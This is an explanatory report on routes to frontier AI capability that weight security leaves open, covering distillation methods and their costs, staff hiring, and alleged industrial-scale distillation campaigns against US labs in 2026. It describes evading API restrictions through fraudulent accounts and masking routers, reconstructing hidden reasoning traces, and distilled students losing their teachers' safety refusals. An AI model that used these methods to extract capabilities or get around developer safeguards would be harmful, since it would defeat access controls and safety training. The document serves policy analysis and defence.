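# Routes to frontier AI capability that weight security leaves open

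## What weight security protects and what it leaves out

A large AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly, using large collections of text and other data, until the model's answers are good. The developer stores the weights in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model. Weight security consists of measures that keep outsiders and insiders from copying the file, such as encryption, restricting access to a few people, and limiting how much data can leave a network.

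Companies and governments care about weight security because stolen weights could give a criminal group or a foreign state a highly capable model whose use nobody monitors. But a rival can also approach the best models without stealing weights. It can train its own model on a better model's answers, hire the people who built the better model, read what other laboratories publish, or pick up methods they meant to keep secret. The people who built the better model can also leave and found a rival themselves. How many organisations reach the frontier therefore depends partly on how much these other routes deliver, and much of the evidence about them comes from companies and governments with a stake in the answer.

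### Holders and frontier actors

The frontier is the capability of the best models at a given time, so it moves. A rival's lag is how many months or years its best model is behind the best model anywhere. If a laboratory's best model in October matches the leader's best model from April, its lag is six months.

Frontier capability includes unreleased models. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a stronger system called Model 2 and said it had no current plans to release it, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Estimates of a rival's lag that are based on release dates miss such models, and they can be too high or too low because the rival may also be holding models back.

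A frontier actor is an organisation that can train models within a stated lag of the best one, here six months. A holder is an organisation that can run a frontier-level model, whether or not it could train one. Paying customers and people who gain access without permission are not holders, because the developer runs the model and can cut them off. In April 2026, for example, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a software flaw to obtain and use an access key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody had accessed the weights.

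Suppose four companies can train models within six months of the best. The best model's weights leak, and ten other organisations with enough chips download them. Fourteen organisations now hold a frontier model, but still only four can train one. Nine months later, those four have trained successors, while the other ten have the leaked model, perhaps somewhat improved. Unless more weights leak, the number of organisations holding a frontier model falls back to four.

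*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports on a model from the French company Mistral, in January 2024, and on Meta's LLaMA, in March 2023.

### What the file gives a thief

According to Nevo and colleagues, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things to use the model. One is the computing power to run it, which they estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the model's layout before training, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are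 from an earlier generation, but the gap between training and running costs explains why someone would steal a model. The thief also escapes the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train the model further for purposes the developer would refuse to serve.

The stolen file does not include the developer's chips, staff, training data or unfinished experiments, so it helps the thief only a little in building the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later study of unpublished methods, notes that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. The thief can also use the stolen model to write training material for a new one, with no account to suspend and no limit on the number of questions. A thief who already has a research team and a large computing cluster gains much more from this than one who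 has neither.

The weight file's size makes it defensible. Frontier models took up terabytes in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues expected them to grow. If a developer caps the traffic out of its secure network at ten megabits per second, a two-terabyte file takes more than eighteen days to leave, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing. A ten-kilobyte note describing a training trick takes less than a hundredth of a second, and an engineer can also remember the trick and take it out without using the network. Most staff never need to read the full weights, so a company can keep the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. The architecture is harder to restrict, because the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run faster both need to know it.

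Weight theft partly overlaps with the other routes. The 2024 study lists 38 ways to get at weights, and one of them is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Experts consulted for the study gave even the strongest state operations only a 40 to 60 percent chance of success with it, and most agreed that the estimates for attacks specific to AI were very uncertain. The study does not cover the misuse of ordinary customer access.

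### How well laboratories guard the file

RAND grades weight security in five levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees, and SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed hacking groups. SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most, and RAND defines it cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". The attackers' budgets range from about $1,000 and a few days of one person's work to $1 billion and a thousand specialists working for years. The levels come from interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels.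 Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state operation.

Anthropic reports its security under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), rather than as a RAND level. It first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and has described the security half of the standard as protecting weights against "non-state threat actors". Its August 2026 risk report keeps that scope. According to ai.rud.is, the protections cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. That looks close to SL3, and perhaps a little short of it on insiders. Anthropic lists ten controls, including caps on outgoing bandwidth and two-person approval for access to weights, but it has redacted caveats to six of them without saying which six.

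Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the bar for stopping such insiders and states. Its admission about itself is credible because it goes against the company's interest. Its claim about competitors is weaker evidence because it can't fully see their defences. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of the company's safety policy names SL4 in its recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that some safeguards are difficult for one company to achieve alone.

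The number of places that need guarding is also growing. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists Claude models running on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, with a government version on Amazon's networks for secret and top-secret work. Serving a model to customers requires having its weights on the machines that run it. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the August document predicts that weight security will get harder as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies.

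It also argues that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive each time a developer makes it harder to extract a model's capabilities through customer accounts, whether by checking who its customers are or by making the outputs less useful for distillation. By the same reasoning, securing the weights well ought to give a determined rival more reason to target a company's outputs, staff and unpublished methods.

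### The inputs and the routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name compute (processing power), data and algorithms as the three main inputs to a modern AI model. People are worth counting as a fourth, because much of what a laboratory knows is tacit knowledge, which its staff carry and nobody has fully written down. Algorithms are of little use to an organisation where no one can make them work. Each route adds to some of a rival's inputs, but the rival must still find the rest.

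| Route | What reaches the rival | Input it adds to |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's outputs | The stronger model's answers, sometimes with its step-by-step working | Data |
| Hiring researchers from another laboratory | Experience, judgement and remembered methods | People, and some algorithms |
| Founding a new laboratory (a spinout) | A team that has already built strong models elsewhere | People, and some algorithms |
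| Reading papers and technical reports | Methods that their developers chose to publish | Algorithms |
| Picking up unpublished methods | Methods that leak, or that the rival discovers for itself | Algorithms |

No row in the table adds compute, so chips and money limit every route. Outputs come closest to an exception, because the first developer has already paid for the training that made the answers good, and a rival that learns from them may need less training of its own. A stolen weight file does not fit in the table because it contains the result of all four inputs as of one date.

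### Effective compute

Compute and algorithms can stand in for each other to some extent. A laboratory that finds a way to reach the same performance with half the processing has done something much like doubling its stock of chips. Researchers express this as effective compute:

E = C × A

C is the computing power used in training. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a starting year. If today's methods need a third of the compute that the starting year's methods needed to reach the same level of performance, A is 3.

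Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite roughly fivefold annual growth in compute (C) for frontier models and about threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency (A), so effective compute (E) grows about fifteenfold a year. If the growth is steady, a six-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 3.9 times in effective compute (the square root of 15). A rival with as much compute as the leader but methods a year out of date has a third of the leader's effective compute and trails by about five months. A rival with the leader's current methods and a fifth of its compute trails by about seven months. The first rival is therefore within the six-month cut-off for a frontier actor, and the second is just outside it.

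These figures are too rough to settle a close case. The threefold rate comes from language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, over which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Laboratories only later began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to train models that reason step by step. If the halving time were now six months, A would grow fourfold a year, and if it were twelve months, twofold. E would then grow twentyfold or tenfold a year, and the six-month gap would be a factor of 4.5 or 3.2. The fivefold rate for C is also a round figure, which the RAND study takes from other research.

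C is also hard to observe from outside. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of compute, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare this with an outside estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek's algorithms look extraordinarily efficient if one counts only the smaller figure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit part of DeepSeek's success to better algorithms, including distillation, but the size of that part depends heavily on which costs one counts.

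Estimates of effective compute based on the main training run also miss much of the gain from later techniques, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples, which can greatly improve a model's abilities at low cost. Two laboratories with equal E can therefore have models of quite different ability, and a gap of 3.9 times in E need not mean a six-month lag in ability.

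## How one model is trained on another model's outputs

Distillation is one of the later techniques whose gains effective compute does not include. It trains one model, called the student, on the answers of a better model, called the teacher. The student's extra training can cost very little compared with the gain. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A rival can distill another company's model if it can collect enough of that model's answers.

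### From base model to student

The rival first chooses a base model to turn into the student. It can use its own or download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Most of the experiments below start from Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, in versions with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers in the weight file).

The remaining steps are to write prompts, collect the teacher's answers, filter them and fine-tune the student. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe each step in *s1*. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Slightly more than half were mathematics problems from websites, and the rest included science olympiads, law-school admission tests and interview puzzles from trading firms. They sent every question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model through its API (application programming interface),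 which lets customers' software call the model. They saved each answer with its reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that the model writes before answering.

The researchers lost about 4,900 questions to API errors and another 2,500 to formatting faults. They then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning traces. They also removed questions that overlapped with the tests they planned to use. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

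Developers disagree about whether to discard the teacher model's wrong answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek kept only correct solutions when it trained student models on the outputs of R1, its 2025 reasoning model. Muennighoff's team deliberately kept wrong answers to capture the process of reasoning, and their automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 correct. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training on the wrong traces that others discard. If wrong answers are useful, a rival doesn't need an answer key and wastes fewer of the outputs it pays for.

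### What the student learns to match

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The student can therefore imitate either the teacher's probabilities or the text the teacher produced.

To match the probabilities, training reduces this quantity, summed over every position t in the text:

L_match = Σ_t Σ_v P(v) × log [ P(v) / S(v) ]

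P(v) is the probability that the teacher assigns to token v at that position, and S(v) is the student's. The inner sum, taken over the whole vocabulary, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the student's probabilities exactly match the teacher's.

To imitate text, training reduces a simpler quantity:

L_text = − Σ_t log S(y_t)

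Here y_t is the token that the teacher actually wrote at position t. The student only has to make the teacher's words more probable.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. L_match is 0.184 (with natural logarithms). L_text depends on which token the teacher happens to write, and averages 0.986. The difference, 0.802, comes from the randomness in the teacher's choice of token, which the student can't change. Minimizing either quantity therefore moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities, provided the text is sampled from those same probabilities. Imitating text is noisier and needs more examples, because each position gives the student one token and no probabilities.

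An API normally permits only the second form, because it returns text. Some services have also returned probabilities for a few likely tokens, but returning the full set would mean sending a number for every vocabulary entry at every position. That would be unwieldy for ordinary customers and useful to competitors. The teacher and student models also often divide text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare.

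Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute all of its output probabilities, so a stolen or open-weight teacher allows more efficient training than a customer account does. It also allows on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it, so training corrects the student's own mistakes. Sampling from the student throughout training takes a lot of compute. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports that training on only the opening part of each output matches the full method with 2 to 40 times less processing.

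### The teacher as grader and as task-writer

A rival can also use a teacher during reinforcement learning (RL), in which the student attempts a task several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. A short program can score attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, but scoring a legal memo takes judgement, so the rival can send each attempt to a stronger model with a rubric (a list of criteria) and use the returned score as the reward. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists rubric-based grading among the requests the company attributes to DeepSeek.

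The RL method used for R1 turns scores into training signals by comparing attempts at the same question:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four attempts score 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the best attempt +1.3 and the worst −1.3. A consistently harsh grader does no damage, because only the differences within the group count. The rival pays mostly for the teacher to read the attempts, since a score is only a few tokens long.

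Model graders work less well as tasks get longer and more open-ended. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes them as robust for short answers that they can check against a known solution, but much less dependable for long-form writing. DeepSeek trained a separate model to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers judged by one of its earlier models. When DeepSeek trained on these scores for too long, they kept rising while results on programming contests fell. It used the scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

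RL also needs a large supply of tasks, ideally with a way to check the result. A strong model can write these, for example a programming problem with the tests that a correct solution must pass. Anthropic describes rivals generating tens of thousands of unique tasks this way. The student then finds its own solutions, so the teacher's solutions don't limit how capable it can become. However, the rival has to pay for the RL, an expense it would avoid by training the student to imitate the teacher.

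### Why copying costs less than discovering

Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries. If training samples 16 attempts per question, all 16 fail 98 percent of the time. When that happens, every attempt gets the same score and the student learns nothing from the question. The student needs about 1,000 attempts on average to produce one success. A teacher that solves the problem four times in five produces a correct solution after 1.25 attempts on average, and the student can train on it directly. The student's developer then pays only for the solution, because the teacher's developer already paid for the search.

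DeepSeek tested this on two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. It trained one copy with RL alone on mathematics, code and science tasks for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the run sampled over five million attempts. DeepSeek trained the other copy, without RL, on 800,000 examples written by R1, going through the set two or three times.

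| Test | RL alone (%) | Distilled from R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American school mathematics contest) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The comparison favours distillation in that it leaves out the training of R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that went through its own long RL training. It is still the relevant comparison for a rival that can get R1's outputs, but it is a poor guide to which method makes better use of a fixed amount of compute. DeepSeek also measured its own models, but it published the students' weights, and other researchers have tested some of them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter student solved clearly more problems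 than its base model at every number of attempts.

DeepSeek estimates that the RL behind R1 cost $294,000, including $10,000 for preparing fine-tuning data and assuming $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the base model, which cost far more. According to an *Economist* article in the Hindustan Times, RL and related methods took about 5 percent of American firms' computing power in early 2024 and now take more than half. Distillation lets a rival skip much of that spending, but the rival still has to train or download a good base model.

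The same article reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on "a popular mathematics test" rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. It cites a paper from the July 2026 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* but doesn't name the paper, the student or the test. The description fits the six R1 students DeepSeek released, which have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. None of them scores 45.8 percent on the tests in DeepSeek's report, so the study probably used another test or other settings. The gain is plausible, but the DeepSeek table is better evidence because the design of the experiment behind it is public.

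### How few examples are enough

Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the *s1* student's AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. The score reached 56.7 percent with budget forcing, which controls how long the model reasons by either cutting the reasoning off or adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop. The teacher, Gemini, scored 60.0 percent. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 50.0 to 56.7 percent is two extra problems. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most, and perhaps all, of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such tests to the drop in scores when reasoning is cut short. The seven-problem gain from fine-tuning alone is more secure.

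Muennighoff's team owed part of its result to the model it started from, an "Instruct" version of Qwen. Hu, Lu and colleagues point out in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) that such versions have typically already been through some RL. Hu's team repeated the experiment on the plain 32-billion-parameter base. They had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, and kept all the answers, including the 15 percent that were wrong. The student's average on AIME 2024 rose from 16.8 to 61.2 percent. Three models that other teams had trained by RL on the same base, with 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored between 27.3 and 50.6 percent.

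Training on old AIME problems probably helps with new ones, so the AIME result overstates the gain from distillation. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the student scored 60.0 percent, 25 points above the base model but only 2.3 points above the best RL model. A student trained on just 100 examples beat all three RL models on AIME 2025.

So few examples are unlikely to contain much new mathematics. Hu and colleagues found that the training changed how the student worked. It expressed doubt, backtracked, and tried other approaches far more often than the RL models did. When they blocked words such as "wait" and "alternatively", the student's AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2 to 50.3 percent, still about level with the best RL model, so it had evidently learned more than its teacher's verbal habits.

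More examples can still help, but the quality of the teacher also matters. Muennighoff and colleagues list two other 32-billion-parameter students, each trained on 17,000 examples. The one taught by R1 scored 63.3 percent on AIME 2024. The one taught by a weaker Qwen reasoning model scored 43.3 percent, less than the *s1* student, which had a seventeenth of the data. DeepSeek's student, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6 percent. Open datasets have grown even larger. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes one with 3.2 million solutions to 540,000 problems, whose makers won a prize in a mathematics competition for AI.

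Evidence is mixed on how much careful selection of training examples helps. Muennighoff's team found that choosing examples at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered AIME scores by about 30 percent. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that picking 1,000 examples from 100,000 to target the student's weak skills gained only about 1.5 percentage points over random choice. The two projects used different starting models and example pools, so a rival shouldn't count on careful selection to make up for having fewer examples.

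### Traces and final answers

The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, but the trace behind it can run to thousands of tokens, all of which the student can imitate, including the false starts and checks. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a paper mainly about defences, reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 74.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when trained on full traces and 6.1 percent when trained on final answers only. On the harder MATH problems the scores were 44.2 and 10.4 percent, and two students from Llama, Meta's open-weight family, showed the same pattern.

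That experiment overstates what a company gains by hiding traces. A student trained only on final answers learns to write them without working anything out, which is a poor approach for a small model. But a real API usually returns an explanation with the answer. *When Internalization Fails* (2026) found that the text a teacher writes after its reasoning gave the best balance of accuracy and length among the shortened targets tested. Partial traces also help. In *Distilling the Essence* (Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026), students trained on the first half of every example kept about 94 percent of their performance on mathematics tests.

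A rival can also have a model write new reasoning that connects a question to its answer. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a fine-tuning experiment that gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer and asked for a short account of the steps between them. Two rounds of requests produced usable reasoning for 2,408 of 2,674 examples, or 90.1 percent. Another method, Trace Inversion, trains a separate model to write plausible reasoning from the question, the answer and, where available, a summary. According to *TraceForge* (2026), student models trained on this reasoning can outperform those trained on answers alone, and sometimes those trained on the original traces, although results on coding were weaker.

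Reasoning traces are much more useful than answers alone, but a company that hides them removes only part of the benefit to a rival. The rival must pay for more text and accept that some of the reasoning is invented.

### What the answers cost

If a rival makes 10 million requests and each returns 5,000 tokens of output, including reasoning, it collects 50 billion tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, that would cost $1 million, and 151 million such requests would cost about $15 million. The *Economist* article cites Anthropic as finding that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

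| Requests | Output tokens | Cost at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 59,000 (the whole *s1* question pool) | 0.3 billion | $5,900 |
| 800,000 (the size of DeepSeek's dataset) | 4 billion | $80,000 |
| 10 million | 50 billion | $1 million |
| 151 million | 755 billion | $15.1 million |

The table applies the same assumed price and length to every row, so it doesn't show the actual costs for *s1* or DeepSeek. DeepSeek, for example, ran its own teacher. The table also leaves out the cost of input tokens. When a model works through a long task with tools, each request may include the whole history so far. With 20,000 input tokens per request at $4 per million, the 10-million-request bill rises from $1 million to $1.8 million. If the rival throws away half of the answers, the cost per useful example doubles. Bulk discounts and shorter outputs lower the bill. A grading request, for example, may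 need only a few hundred tokens of output.

Besides buying the answers, the rival has to train the student on them. One pass over 755 billion tokens with a student of several hundred billion parameters takes far more computing than the seven chip-hours of *s1*. The rival also needs staff who know which skills to ask for and how to tell whether the student has acquired them. But a few million dollars for data is small beside the cost of training a frontier model, so the price of the answers is unlikely to stop a well-funded company.

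### What the student's base allows

In 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* made what seemed a strong case against this route. Fine-tuning open models to imitate systems such as ChatGPT improved their style and how well they followed instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Human raters still had trouble telling the imitations from the originals. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a powerful base model, but that a rival with an equally good base model could easily copy the rest.

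Since then, reasoning models have appeared, and they produce long traces that a student can follow. Earlier students imitated short replies, which show what a good answer looks like but little about how to reach one. Open-weight base models have also become much better. The Qwen model that Muennighoff's team started from scored 84 percent on MATH-500 before they trained it. The part of the 2023 argument about base models still holds, and much of the later success depends on good base models being free to download.

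The performance of DeepSeek's student models depended heavily on the base model. The Qwen students all learned from the same 800,000 examples. On AIME 2024 they scored 28.9 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 at 7 billion, 69.7 at 14 billion and 72.6 at 32 billion, while R1 scored 79.8. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0, lower than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, though it did better on science questions.

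A stronger teacher doesn't always help a weak student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models learned better from shorter, simpler reasoning than from longer, more complex reasoning, and best from a mixture of the two. Even a correct solution can be useless to a student that can't continue from its middle. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) offers a test for this, which gives the student part of a correct solution and counts how often it finishes correctly.

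Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate new knowledge from better use of existing knowledge. They distinguished accuracy, the chance of solving a question in one try, from capability, the chance of solving it at least once in many tries. If the chance per try is p, the capability over k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.3 percent and k at 256, that is about 54 percent, so repeated sampling reveals abilities that a single try would usually miss.

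Kim and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with two students. DeepSeek had trained one on 800,000 examples. Kim and colleagues trained the other only on questions that the base model could already solve at least occasionally, so that it would learn a way of reasoning but no new mathematics. Their student scored 68 percent on MATH-500, against 60 percent for the base model, but this advantage disappeared when the models had many tries at each problem. DeepSeek's student solved 70.0 percent of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 tries, against 56.7 percent for the base model. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends capability only when it brings in new knowledge.

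The comparison doesn't quite establish that. Their student trained on at most 30,000 examples and had a different teacher, so the volume of data could explain some of the gap. They also acknowledge that they tested only small models on mathematics. Whichever explanation is right, the practical lesson for a rival is that a thousand examples can make a model use its existing abilities more reliably, but expanding those abilities probably takes far more.

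### Scores that run ahead of ability

A student can look better on a test than it is in general use. DeepSeek's smallest student scored 28.9 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of late 2024, scored 16.0 percent. But the student scored 33.8 percent on science questions against Claude's 65.0, and 16.9 percent on programming against Claude's 38.9. The 32-billion-parameter student was far ahead of Claude in mathematics and still slightly behind it in science.

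*ReJump* (2025) also found that distillation can lower the base model's success rate, even though the student comes to reason like its teacher. The paper compares base, teacher and student models on mathematics problems and an arithmetic puzzle. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), safety training often fails to carry over, so a rival may get the ability without the refusals that the teacher's developer built in.

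The experiments also don't test students at the scale that matters most here. All the students above have 70 billion parameters or fewer, and most have a much larger teacher. A company near the frontier would train a student closer to the teacher's size, on long tasks with tools as well as contest mathematics. Such a student should have more capacity to learn, but it would also start with more of the teacher's skills, so the large gains of weak students are a poor guide to how much it would improve.

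### No teacher beyond the frontier

Imitation gives a student model no examples of skills its teacher lacks. The leading developer can distil its own larger models into smaller ones, but it cannot buy answers from a better model. DeepSeek concludes that further progress may still need stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

That limit applies only to imitation. A student can match or pass its teacher on particular tests, especially if it learns from several teachers or is then trained further with RL. DeepSeek deliberately left RL out when training its distilled models, and expected that adding it would improve them substantially. A rival can therefore use distillation to reach a good starting point with little compute, then spend its own compute on finding further improvements. As its model approaches the teacher, there is less left to copy, and more of the progress has to come from the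 rival's own compute.

Outsiders can't collect answers from a model that its developer keeps internal, as Anthropic does with Model 2. The best teacher they can buy access to may therefore be weaker than the best model that exists.

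## Distillation campaigns against US labs and the defences

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict customers from training competing models on their outputs. A Chinese laboratory that wants those outputs as training data usually has to break the rules or buy from someone who does. US companies and officials accuse several laboratories of having done so since at least late 2024, though most of the public evidence comes from the accusers.

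### The record from February to November 2026

Suspicions of distillation began with DeepSeek. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an essay in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 (Taipei Times, 2026).

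On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the House of Representatives committee on competition with China in a letter that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked the source of the requests. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation, according to a Reuters report carried by The News, a Pakistani newspaper. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. Google also found that attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models had increased over the previous year.

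On 23 February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and the model's reply). It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, and over 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted coding and tool use, while DeepSeek targeted reasoning and grading. DeepSeek also had Claude write alternative answers to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks it probably used to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

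Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival that can switch this quickly can keep distilling from the newest public model.

The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill US models, but he named no companies (Defense One, 2026). He conceded that the resulting models don't match the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). The memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with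 AI companies, developing best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, criticises the memorandum for giving no specific mechanism for accountability.

On 24 April the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). In June President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, as part of a wider memorandum (The Next Web, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*).

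The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* in September. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's international brand) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

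Some details in the advisory are questionable. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still falls outside the period they give. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights openly. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make the advisory a poor guide to which models were distilled to train which others.

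Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported new campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them. The last column below divides each count by the number of days it covers.

| Company | Period counted, 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
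| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic gives no total. Its five counts add up to about 190 million, but they cover such different periods that the sum is a poor measure of the pace. DeepSeek's count is about 80 times its February figure. DeepSeek may have expanded its campaign, and Anthropic may also have become better at recognising DeepSeek's traffic.

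The counts also overstate how many training examples the companies gained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected. Some of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's exchanges were requests from their own customers that the two companies passed to Claude, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those. Companies also used Claude as an ordinary engineering tool. Alibaba had it help with reinforcement-learning environments and research on model architecture, and SenseTime, another of the seven, used it to write its distillation software.

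Anthropic and the agencies disagree about which Claude models Moonshot targeted. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available line, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says the campaigns it found targeted its Opus models, and it names Fable as a target only in Zhipu's case. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but neither explains the difference.

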